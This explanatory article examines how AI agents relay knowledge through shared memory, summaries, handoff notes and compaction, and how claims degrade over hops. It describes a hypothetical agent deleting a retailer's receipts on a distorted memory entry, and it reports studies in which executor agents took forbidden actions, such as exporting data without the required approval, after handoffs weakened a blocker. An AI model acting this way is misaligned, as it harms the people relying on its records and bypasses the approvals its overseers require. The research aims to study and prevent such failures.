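# How much AI agents should trust knowledge relayed through shared memory and summaries

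## What is relayed knowledge, and what can go wrong with it?

Relayed knowledge is information that an AI agent gets from text written by another agent, or by itself earlier, instead of from the original source. The text may be a note in a shared file, a summary of a long conversation, or instructions for whoever continues an unfinished task. The agent reading it often has no other information, because the original web page, email or test result may be in a system it cannot open or may no longer exist. Agents still place orders, change code and answer customers based on these texts, so the people who build and use agents need some idea of how much to trust the texts.

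### Agents, context windows and memory

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when software lets it use tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment system, and returns each result to it so that it can choose the next step. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly defines agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop.

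At every turn of that loop the model works from its context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tools. Engineers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the most tokens the model can take in at once. Some windows now exceed one million tokens. Even so, *Agents that remember* (2026), in which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduces a memory service, describes "context rot", a model's tendency to recall details less accurately as its context fills up, as an unsolved problem. Long jobs can also overflow the window. In both cases some material has to leave the context, and an agent that will need it later must first write it down somewhere else.

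That other place is the agent's memory, which is often just a folder of text files. When several agents can write to and read from one store, they have a shared memory. Each item in it is an entry, such as a fact, a preference, an observation or a rule. Retrieval brings entries back into the context. Many systems retrieve by similarity. The software converts the query and the entries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the query. A summary is a shorter text that a model writes to stand in for a longer one, and a reader who has only the summary cannot tell what the model left out.

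### The life of an entry

Suppose a retailer runs three agents. In March, its buying agent reads on a supplier's help page that the supplier accepts returns without a receipt within 30 days of delivery, and writes this in the shared memory. In April, a reporting agent condenses dozens of supplier notes into one page and shortens this one to "accepts returns without a receipt". In June, a returns agent that has never had the help page or the original note in its context retrieves that line. It sends back a faulty delivery and deletes the receipts the retailer had on file.

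A memory entry begins as an observation that may already be unreliable. An agent can take a claim from a web page, a tool's output or a user's remark, or it can infer one. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, gives the example of a user who chooses Python for one prototype. If the agent records "prefers Python", it has turned a single choice into a lasting preference.

Then the agent writes. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a write to shared memory as a tuple of five parts:

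*w* = (*a*, *c*, *s*, *t*, *p*)

Here *a* is the agent that writes the entry, *c* the content, *s* the scope (who may see the entry), *t* its place in time and *p* its provenance, the record of where the entry came from and what steps it passed through. For the supplier note, *a* is the buying agent, *c* the sentence about returns, *s* perhaps the purchasing team, *t* a day in March and *p* the address of the help page. A plain text file may hold only *c*, in which case the information a later reader could use to judge the sentence was never recorded.

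The next step is consolidation, in which a model rewrites a history of interactions into short entries for later use. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes "dreaming", a version of this for the company's hosted agent service. This scheduled process reviews past sessions and existing memories, extracts patterns from them and reorganises the memory store. Developers can review the changes or let them take effect automatically. According to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a page of personal notes on the feature, a job can take in up to 100 session transcripts, and it writes a new store while leaving the old one intact. The notes also report that Anthropic cautions about entries the process adds to the context of every session, since a wrong entry then reaches all of them.

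The agent that retrieves the entry may have had no part in writing it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task. An agent that works for several hours on such a system keeps using the entries it retrieved at the start, even if another agent has since corrected them.

In the last stage the agent acts. By then the sentence about receipts is a line of text among thousands of others, and its wording gives no sign of whether the agent read it on the supplier's page or received it after two rewritings. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes the consequence for teams of agents: the flawed output of one enters the context of the next as ground truth, and the conclusions drawn there travel on to a third. (The article goes on to recommend a commercial database as part of the cure, but the mechanism does not depend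 on that.)

Real systems are less tidy than this sequence. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, includes ongoing maintenance in the life cycle, which involves removing duplicates, resolving conflicts, deliberately forgetting entries and controlling permissions. An entry can also go through the cycle several times, as one agent acts on it and writes down the result for another. A hop is a step in which an agent reads content and writes its own version for the next reader. The supplier's rule made two hops before anyone acted on it, from the help page to the note and from the note to the summary.

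### Three routes of relay

The supplier's rule travelled through a common store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial product in which several agents use the same store with different rights. A store for a whole organisation might be read-only, while stores for single users also accept new entries, and a log records which agent and session each memory came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that earlier multi-agent frameworks already used a common pool of messages as their memory in practice. Unlike with other routes, the writer does not know who will read the entry, when, or for what purpose. A common store also multiplies the effect of mistakes. When the Chinese technology company Tencent launched a memory for teams of agents in August 2026, Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory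 across a team*, observed that a wrong fact in such a store affects the whole team, whereas before it meant only that one person had to repeat an explanation.

A handoff note has a narrower purpose. When one agent stops, the note describes the state of the work and the next steps so that another agent, or the same model with an empty context, can continue. Anthropic's article on agents that build whole applications explains that the successor benefits from starting with an empty context, but can only pick up the work if the note contains enough information. Sub-agents' reports also pass on work in condensed form. A lead agent divides a task among helpers, each of which can go through tens of thousands of tokens and then return a summary of often 1,000 to 2,000, according to Anthropic. The lead agent therefore sees about a tenth of the material at most. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent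 research system* (2025) compares repeatedly relaying information to the "game of telephone", and recommends that sub-agents save some results in full and send back only a reference to them.

In the last route, an agent relays knowledge to itself. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the software has the model summarise it and then continues from the summary, a process engineers call compaction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. This counts as relay even though the writer and reader are the same agent, because after compaction the agent has no more direct access to the earlier conversation than a stranger would, unless the software has kept a searchable copy. AAIF calls the summary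 a "lossy boundary" and adds that a mistaken conclusion can remain in it after the material behind that conclusion is gone. Users may not notice. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) stopped relying on compaction for long tasks because he could not easily see what it had kept, what it had discarded and which assumptions had carried over, and he came to prefer handoff notes that he could read.

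These routes often overlap. Cloudflare's service, for example, typically extracts entries for its store when an agent's software compacts the context. Developers may also change routes as models change. Anthropic relied on fresh contexts and handoff notes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and the engineers went back to one continuous session with compaction.

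### Five questions about one claim

Suppose the supplier refuses the return. Several different things may have gone wrong, and a remedy for one will not help with the others.

The claim may already have been wrong when the buying agent recorded it. The help page may have been wrong or applied only to private customers, or the agent may have misread it. Copying the claim faithfully only spreads such an error. The designer of Anthropic's application-building system had the same worry about its planning agent, which writes the specification for the other agents. The designer told the planner to avoid detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in them would carry over into everything built afterwards.

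Agents can change a claim as they relay it. The buying agent's note contained the 30-day limit, but the reporting agent's summary omitted it. The summary was plausible, yet it gave the returns agent a broader rule than the supplier had offered. Comparing the summary with the note would reveal the omission, but not whether the note itself was right.

A relayed claim can also become stale, meaning that it was true when written but no longer is. The supplier may have changed its policy in May, for example, which would make every copy wrong even if it matches the original. Margalit and colleagues give the example of one agent that updates a customer's shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one. Checking the help page again would confirm the supplier's current rule, if the page is up to date. Simply preferring the newest entry would not be enough because, as AAIF points out, recent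 speculation should not displace an older decision that somebody approved.

Several entries that repeat a claim may all have the same origin. The returns agent might find the rule in the note, in the summary, and in a list of frequent questions that another agent drafted from the summary, all of which go back to one reading of one page. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if one entry came from the help page, another from the signed contract, and another from a phone call to the supplier. The wording could be identical in both cases, so an agent needs the provenance of the entries to tell them apart, and a summary can easily omit it.

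Even when a claim is true, complete and current, its source may not permit the action an agent would base on it. A supplier's help page is a good enough basis for telling a colleague that no receipt is necessary, but it doesn't give anyone permission to delete the retailer's own records. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) states the general point as "retrieval is not authorization", meaning that evidence that suffices for a low-risk answer may be inadequate for an action with serious consequences. AAIF similarly distinguishes between source material, memory and instruction. A web page is a source, and a note about it may become a memory, but neither should acquire the authority of an approved instruction merely because it has stayed in the store. The distinction matters even more when an outsider has planted the text deliberately, an attack known as memory poisoning.

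An agent can't answer any of these questions with similarity search, which finds the entry about receipts only because its topic matches the query. Margalit and colleagues observe that current memory systems mostly optimise for relevance, recall and compression, the qualities that matter when one agent talks to one user. Research has a similar emphasis. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, quotes a survey of 435 papers which found that the field concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it.

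### Why agents can neither check everything nor ignore what they receive

Going back to the source every time would be an expensive precaution. Anthropic reported in 2025 that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many as chats. If every agent reread what the others had already read, the expense would rise further and dividing the work would lose much of its purpose. The rereading would also fill up the context window, which the notes and summaries were meant to prevent.

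An agent may also have to rely on relayed knowledge because it cannot access the source. The returns agent may have no login for the supplier's portal, and a memory store with careful permissions will sometimes let an agent read a conclusion but not the confidential document behind it. Some sources exist in only one place. Anthropic mentions an agent that searches the web for information held only in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and so cannot find it. Other sources, such as an unrecorded phone call, cannot be consulted again.

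Looking something up during a task also takes longer than reading a prepared answer, and the delay can affect other agents. In the research system Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for each group of sub-agents to finish, so one slow search could hold up the rest.

Agents that ignore relayed knowledge can repeat mistakes and duplicate work. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*, a news report on work by Meta's researchers, describes agents that try a command, see it fail and soon try nearly the same command again, or diagnose an error and later treat it as new. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, two sub-agents investigated the same supply chains because their instructions had not divided the task clearly. O'Reilly's article describes how two agents that do the same job with slightly different settings may also give a colleague inconsistent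 answers to reconcile. Anthropic reports that the Japanese company Rakuten cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97% with the help of memory. That figure comes from a customer testimonial in a product announcement that does not explain how it was measured, so it is better evidence of why companies want such systems than of how much they help.

If the retailer's agent ignored the shared memory, it would have to ask the supplier about its returns policy again for every faulty delivery, or write off goods that it could have sent back. If it trusted the memory completely, it would delete the receipts. Reopening the help page is hardly worth the effort before answering a colleague's casual question, but it is worth it before sending back a delivery. Before deleting the receipts, the agent would need to check the help page and also get permission from someone at the retailer.

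## What happens to a claim when agents summarise it and pass it on?

The supplier's 30-day limit on returns was lost in a single hop, when the reporting agent left it out of the shortened note. Researchers study such losses with transmission chains. One participant receives a text and writes a version of it, the next receives only that version and writes another, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Researchers can then compare each version with the original to see at which hop something changed. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 to study people, and it works in much the same way with language models.

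### Chains of people and chains of models

A simple chain of summaries loses information for two reasons that are hard to separate. A short text holds less than a long one, however carefully written, and each rewriting can add mistakes. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the two causes in an experiment with human writers. They took 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, and paid crowd workers to shorten them in five steps to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 64 characters. Workers in a chain saw only the previous summary. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstract, so any extra loss in the chains had to come from the retelling.

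The chain summaries did worse than the direct ones, especially on the conclusion, which is what most readers want from a medical paper. At a given length, they reported it correctly about 25 percentage points less often. One abstract described a study in which coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but the association reversed after the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain, this result became less clear with each step, and the last summary contradicted the study.

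An intermediate summary can also help. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at summaries that descended from the best version at the previous step, most kinds of fact survived at least as well as in the direct summaries, but the conclusion and the general description of the treatment did not. They suggest that a clear text of 500 characters is easier to condense than an abstract full of jargon. Workers with medical knowledge lost fewer facts than others when they summarised the original abstract, but had no significant advantage when they summarised someone else's summary, presumably because they could not restore facts it had already left out.

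Early work with language models focused more on style than on facts. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 generations, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Texts at the end of a chain often had properties that could not be predicted from the first rewriting, and texts that started out quite different tended to become more similar on these measures. This convergence was stronger when the instructions were freer. The models were from the generation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but it is still unsafe to judge a chain by its first step.

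Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured factual accuracy in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small open models translate English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the individual statements in each English version against the original. One chain through Thai started with a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had received the fine. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock. The last version is in good English, and a reader who had only that version would have little reason to suspect it.

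Several things made the distortion faster or slower:

- The intermediate language mattered a great deal. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts roughly four times as fast through Thai as through French, though the margins of error were wide. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little Thai in training.
- Additional languages made things worse. With French and Thai in every round, only about 6% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds, and with Chinese and German added it was about 5%.
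- Randomness hurt. At the lowest temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words, the text changed slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable.
- Strict instructions to preserve every detail reduced the loss but did not stop it.

The effect of mixing models is less clear. Adding Gemma 2 9B to a translation chain of two other models slowed the loss a little. After ten rounds, 7.5% of the statements still held instead of about 6%, but all the mixed chains ended at about 4%. But in a smaller test in which the models only rephrased English text, the chain with Gemma declined fastest. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and repeated translation damages a text much more than most of what happens in a shared memory.

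It is also unclear how much of this decay comes from the models and how much from the design of the experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models and repeats five such experiments under stricter conditions. The decay of messages in the telephone game was among the effects that vanished or reversed. The audit criticises studies that tell agents to paraphrase a message, including the experiment by Perez and colleagues, because people in a real rumour chain absorb what they hear and retell it from memory. That objection concerns claims about human society. An agent that compacts its context is in fact told to write a summary, so the older designs resemble its situation more than they resemble a human rumour chain. Still, if the effect can disappear when the set-up changes, nobody should apply a rate of decay from one experiment to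 another system.

### Handing over what an agent has only partly worked out

In all of these chains, the first participant had the complete text. An agent that stops halfway through a job has a harder task because it may have to pass on something it doesn't fully understand yet. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules to measure what gets lost in that case.

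An agent in one of these worlds sees a text screen, replies with short actions and tries to reach a goal that nobody has explained to it. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, two of which show the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation, and the agent must use the other to complete it correctly within three moves or the attempt ends. These rules don't appear on the screen, so the agent has to infer them from lamps that change and attempts that suddenly end. Liu calls each attempt a life and gives it 0 to 5 marks, depending on how far the agent gets.

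The worlds' names are invented words, so a model can't recall anything about them from training. Each life begins in a different situation, so knowing a rule helps where memorising a route doesn't. Most importantly, the rules fit into 300 characters. With a note of that length written by the world's designer, the weakest model reached the goal in 95.8% of its lives, compared with 0.6% without one. An agent that does badly in the experiment therefore probably doesn't know the rules, since there was room to write them down and it could have used them.

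Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received a note of at most 300 characters from the one before it and wrote another for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. Over the last four lives, the chain lost between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 48% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what the model gained from having its full history. For four of the models, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, its performance was closer to the single agent's second or third life.

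This comparison changes three things at once. A new agent takes over after each life, the experience shrinks to 300 characters, and the writer of each note works from the previous note and a single life. Liu therefore ran two more versions of the chain, each undoing part of the change. The scores below are GPT-6.1 Sol's on the ten worlds where it had lost the most.

| Condition | What the next player receives | What the writer of the note can read | Mean marks |
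|---|---|---|---|
| Relay (R) | A note of 300 characters | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay (C) | A note of 300 characters | The previous note and the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| Record relay (F) | The full record of earlier lives | Nobody writes a note | 4.29 |
| Memory (M) | Its own complete history | Nobody writes a note | 4.24 |

Since neighbouring rows differ in only one respect, the total loss splits into three parts:

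*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

The first part is the loss from changing the agent, the second is the loss from compressing the experience once, and the third is the loss from compressing it repeatedly. For GPT-6.1 Sol this gives 2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82. Changing the agent caused no measurable loss, since a newcomer with the full record played as well as the agent that had lived through it. Compressing the record into 300 characters once lost 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous one lost another 1.82, which is 70% of the total.

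Liu recovered 70% of the loss without making the notes any longer, just by letting the writer read the record of all earlier lives. The figure was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model that lost about as much in compressing the record once, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the writer can summarise.

The 70% and 82% figures need some caution because they come from the worlds where each model's loss was largest, which will include some where the chain was merely unlucky. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 marks. When the writer could read the record, it recovered 0.39 marks, which is still about 61% of the loss.

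According to Liu, repeated compression does so much harm because notes contain conclusions, while a rule that takes several lives to see exists only as scattered observations that no single agent had reason to think important. Suppose one of the retailer's agents has a return refused and another has one accepted. Someone who could see both delivery dates might work out the 30-day limit. But neither agent knows that the date matters, so both leave it out of their notes, and no later reader can reconstruct the rule.

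The results fit this account fairly well. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks in the worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, and about one mark in those it solved after the fourth life or never. The chain was much better at preserving conclusions than at reaching them. When a note stated a fact correctly, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but when a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. In the worlds where Liu compared the notes' contents, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 24% of the facts when written in the ordinary chain and 47% when the writer could read the whole record.

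Asking the writer for a better note did not help much. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 marks with the plain request, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it had to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Lengthening ordinary notes to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because they then had room for observations as well as conclusions, but lengthening them to 3,000 raised it no further.

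Compaction works like Liu's ordinary chain if each new summary of a long conversation builds on the last one. Liu recommends storing the complete record separately and letting the writer of each new summary read it, and says that this takes up storage but not context. That is true for the agent that continues the work, but the summary writer has to read a record that grows with every handoff and may no longer fit into the context window on a long job. If a system cannot keep the record, Liu recommends a longer summary.

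It's unclear how large the loss would be in real work. The worlds are small and artificial, the models come from only two providers, and Liu has not published the code. Liu does not claim that the size of the loss carries over to other settings, such as software engineering. Chains of people did better in the experiment that inspired this one. Each chain had eight players, who each got two lives in an unfamiliar video game and a message from the previous player. The chains learned about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. However, those players did not face a new starting situation each time, so a message could describe a route that worked.

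### A requirement that turns into a remark

A handoff note can also mention every topic and still change what the next agent does. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to send a vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. A reviewing agent notices that the required security approval is missing, but the handoff note describes the approval as a formality that someone can complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is still missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

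Sun and colleagues call the missing approval a blocker, a condition that rules out certain actions until someone resolves it. They describe it with four fields:

*z* = (*s*, *q*, *o*, *f*)

Here *s* is the instruction to stop, *q* the unresolved prerequisite, *o* the person or role authorised to resolve it, and *f* a safe alternative in the meantime. The note in the example keeps part of *q* but loses *s*. The researchers say a handoff deactivates a blocker when it weakens the blocker like this or drops it entirely.

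The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations, using invented office tasks such as sharing restricted documents or exporting customer data. In every episode, a reviewer with the full context had correctly identified the blocker. A model then wrote a handoff note, and an executor that could see the note but not the underlying policy chose an action. When the note carried the blocker forward in full, the blocker never lost its force and the executor never chose a forbidden action.

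Other kinds of handoff did much worse. Notes that left the unresolved approval to the next agent deactivated the blocker in 76.7% of cases, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Compression over several hops deactivated the blocker more often, in 97.2% of cases, but led to fewer forbidden actions, in 31.9%. An executor's actions depend on its own policy as well as on the note, and a note that downplays a requirement may be more dangerous than one that has lost most of its content. When the compressed note had to keep a fixed set of fields, deactivation fell to 27.8% and there were no forbidden actions.

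These percentages come from handoffs that the researchers staged under set conditions, so they don't estimate how often ordinary agents lose a constraint. Each condition prescribed a type of note, such as one that puts the plan first or one that repeatedly describes the risk as low. In the condition that produced the 97.2% figure, a single model response simulated every hop, with no separate agents passing notes. The executor was also told to treat the note as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat stop it. Results varied widely between models. In a smaller panel with other models, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning deactivated only 2.9% of the blockers across all conditions and took no forbidden action, whereas in the main experiment DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning chose forbidden actions in 58.3% of its episodes.

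The repair results may be more useful than the failure rates. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues ran 64 damaged notes through two executors each, for 128 runs. With the damaged notes, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. After the researchers restored all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to 0.0%. Executors instructed to obey explicit blockers will do better once they have one, so this is stronger evidence that the note was the weak point than that the repair would work everywhere.

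In a related test with fresh notes, 81.2% of the runs without any repair ended in a forbidden action. Adding only the prerequisite, that approval was missing, reduced this to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop reduced it to zero. For a returns agent, "the supplier has not confirmed the return" would therefore be a weak note. "Do not delete the receipts until the supplier has confirmed the return" would be better because it gives the next agent an instruction to follow, which is lost if a summary shortens it to the first version.

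The researchers also prevented most of the harm without changing the notes. A prompt that told the executor to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the notes still had a deactivated blocker. A company that looked only at final actions would conclude that its handoffs were fine. But the protection is lost if another agent reads the same note without that prompt or copies the note into shared memory.

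### Doubt that stays behind

The reviewer in those experiments wrote its finding down, but an agent's uncertainty may never reach the note at all. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this can happen because agents normally pass each other a finished product, such as a search query, a completed form field or an answer. The product shows what the agent decided but not how close the decision was. They use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where a shaky decision looks reliable to the next agent because it arrives in this finished form.

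Their example is an agent that has to choose between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It passes on only the most probable query, which is the same in both cases. If π₁ and π₂ stand for the two sets of probabilities and Φ for the step that picks a winner, then

π₁ ≠ π₂, but Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂)

The next agent can still assess the query, for instance by checking whether the results make sense. But any estimate it calculates from the query alone will be the same for the confident choice and the near tie, because the previous agent didn't pass on the information that distinguishes them.

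Shi and colleagues therefore propose attaching a signal of uncertainty to whatever an agent passes on. To compare several kinds of signal, they had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions with the help of a web search. They sampled 20 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. If *pᵢ* is the share of the answers in group *i*, the model's uncertainty is the entropy of these shares:

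*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

*H* is zero when all 20 answers agree and grows as the answers spread across more groups. The researchers then tested how well a second component could tell the uncertain cases from the others from only one answer and one kind of signal. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that the component ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

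With the answer alone, the AUROC was 0.618, so answers contain a little information about the model's uncertainty. Adding a numerical uncertainty score raised it to 0.667, and adding a description of the uncertainty in words raised it to 0.785. The best result, 0.874, came from the model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network from which it produces text. This is consistent with the argument that an answer leaves out information that the model's internal state still contains.

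The paper gives much weaker evidence that the proposal would improve what agents do. Its test measured whether a component could detect doubt, not whether an agent that knew about the doubt would check, ask or stop when it should. The paper includes a chart in which several models were less overconfident when they had an uncertainty signal, but it gives few details about how the researchers obtained that result. The main comparison also used only one model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers chose because it was often unsure.

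Even a perfect signal of this type would miss some errors, because entropy measures whether a model's answers agree with each other. If an agent misreads the supplier's help page in the same way 20 times out of 20, its entropy is zero, and the note it writes would carry no warning.

As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, passing on hidden states requires access to the inside of the model and a receiver that can interpret them, which rules out most teams that combine models from different companies. For agents that communicate through notes, their results support recording a sentence about what is uncertain rather than a bare number. If the buying agent records "the page may apply only to private customers" instead of "confidence 0.6", the returns agent learns what to check as well as that something may be wrong.

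But a written doubt can be lost or changed in the next rewrite, like any other sentence. In Liu's experiment, asking writers to flag what they had verified and record what they couldn't explain did not improve the chain's results. With notes of 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.49 marks with this request and 3.83 without it. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the executors could mention a missing approval and still proceed. A written doubt probably has a better chance of affecting the outcome if it comes with an instruction, such as "check the contract before sending anything back", though none of these experiments tested that combination over several hops.

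## How far should confidence fall with each retelling and with age?

A returns agent that can't tell whether "accepts returns without a receipt" matches the supplier's page can still estimate how often retelling changes a claim and lower its confidence to match. Philosophers and mathematicians worked on this problem long before computers, because courts and historians also have to rely on secondhand accounts.

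### Early work on hearsay

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that testimony gets weaker with each step away from the event. A credible witness's account is good proof, a second person's report of it is weaker, and a third person's report of the second is weaker still. He pointed out that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record but not a copy of that copy. He also complained that people often trust a claim more because many authors have repeated it over the centuries. In his view, "no probability can rise higher than its first original", so a hundred writers who cite one witness add nothing to what that witness knew.

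Locke still saw a use for second-hand knowledge, since we have no other evidence for much of history. He also thought it reasonable to rely on a remembered conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, because nobody can keep every proof in mind. He thought the mistake was to store a conclusion without first examining it properly. The same applies to an agent that works from its own old notes.

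In *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), the clergyman George Hooper worked out how much credibility a report loses with each retelling. Suppose someone tells you that you have gained £1,200, and you would pay up to a sixth of that to insure against the report being false. The report is then worth £1,000 to you. If you hear it instead from a second, equally reliable person who heard it from the first, it is worth five sixths of £1,000, or about £833. Each further reporter takes off a sixth of the remaining value. Hooper noticed that this is the same calculation as discounting a future payment. At 6% interest, money due in 12 years is worth about half as much today, so a report loses about half its certainty after 12 reporters if each passes on 100/106 of it.

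The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a similar example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. If a story passes through a chain of 20 witnesses and each is right nine times out of ten, the probability that the story is true drops below one eighth. He compared this to the way an object looks dimmer through more panes of glass.

Both calculations multiply the reliabilities together, so the result approaches zero as the chain gets longer. Your confidence in the claim shouldn't approach zero too, because a worthless report should leave your belief unchanged. Laplace worked out a more careful version, which also applies to agents, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his main treatise on probability.

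### Two formulas for a yes-or-no claim

Take a claim that is either true or false, such as "the supplier accepts returns without a receipt". Let *p* be the probability that a hop leaves the claim unchanged, called the hop's fidelity, and let *n* be the number of hops. Assume for now that the first agent read the page correctly, that every hop has the same fidelity, and that an error at one hop does not affect the chance of an error at the next.

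The probability that no hop changes the claim is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

The final version can also be correct if two errors cancel out, for example if one agent turns "accepts" into "refuses" and a later one turns it back. Let *c*ₖ be the probability that the claim is correct after *k* hops. It is correct after the next hop if it was correct and the hop preserves it, or if it was wrong and the hop reverses it:

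*c*ₖ₊₁ = *p* *c*ₖ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*ₖ)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

*c*ₖ₊₁ − ½ = (2*p* − 1)(*c*ₖ − ½)

So each hop multiplies the distance from ½ by 2*p* − 1. The chain starts with a correct claim, *c*₀ = 1, and after *n* hops

*c*ₙ = (1 + (2*p* − 1)ⁿ) / 2

If each hop has a fidelity of 95%, then after five hops there is a 77.4% chance that no error occurred and a 79.5% chance that the final value is correct. The 95% and all the rates and costs in the supplier examples below are invented to show how the formulas behave. They don't measure how well any real agent performs.

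The two formulas give similar results for short chains, but they have different uses. Someone who only needs to know whether the supplier accepts such returns can use *c*ₙ. If agents along the way also acted on the claim, *p*ⁿ is the relevant figure, because an error that a later agent reversed may already have caused a wrong order.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies the product formula to chains of agents that delegate tasks to each other. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, the chain produces a correct result about 61% of the time. Mittal also considers a check at each hop that catches some of the errors. In the supplier example, checks that caught and corrected half the errors would raise the fidelity of each hop from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance of five hops without an error from 77.4% to 88.1%. The paper is theoretical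 and has no measurements from real agents.

### What the reader believed beforehand

The probability that a relayed claim is true depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with, as well as on how likely each hop is to preserve it. So if a hop has a 95% chance of preserving a claim, a claim you receive after that hop isn't necessarily 95% likely to be true.

Suppose 1,000 notes each cover a different supplier, and only 20% of the suppliers accept returns without a receipt. After one hop, 190 of the 200 notes about suppliers that accept these returns are still correct, but 40 of the 800 notes about the other suppliers now wrongly read "accepts". An agent that reads "accepts" therefore has one of 230 notes, of which 190 are right, so its confidence should be about 0.83. After five hops, about 159 of the "accepts" notes are right and 164 are wrong, so its confidence should fall to 0.49.

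This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. If π is the prior, the probability before the agent read the note, then

P(true | note states it) = π *c*ₙ / (π *c*ₙ + (1 − π)(1 − *c*ₙ))

| Hops | No error at any hop | Correct final value | Confidence with a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 90.3% | 90.5% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 86.5% | 0.61 |
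| 5 | 77.4% | 79.5% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 67.4% | 0.34 |
| 20 | 35.8% | 56.1% | 0.24 |

As the number of hops grows, the last column approaches the prior of 0.2. The note becomes almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't count against the claim. After five hops, it still raises the agent's confidence from 0.2 to about 0.5.

An agent can therefore accept less faithful retellings of ordinary claims than of surprising ones. If 80% of suppliers accepted returns without a receipt, the agent could be about 94% confident after the same five hops.

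### Claims with many possible values

Many entries contain a number, a name or a date instead of a yes or no. Laplace modelled this with an urn that contains numbered tickets. One witness sees which ticket someone draws and tells a second, who tells a third, and so on. When a witness gives a wrong number, every other number is equally likely. With *m* possible values, the probability that the final one is correct is

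*c*ₙ = 1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*) × ((*mp* − 1)/(*m* − 1))ⁿ

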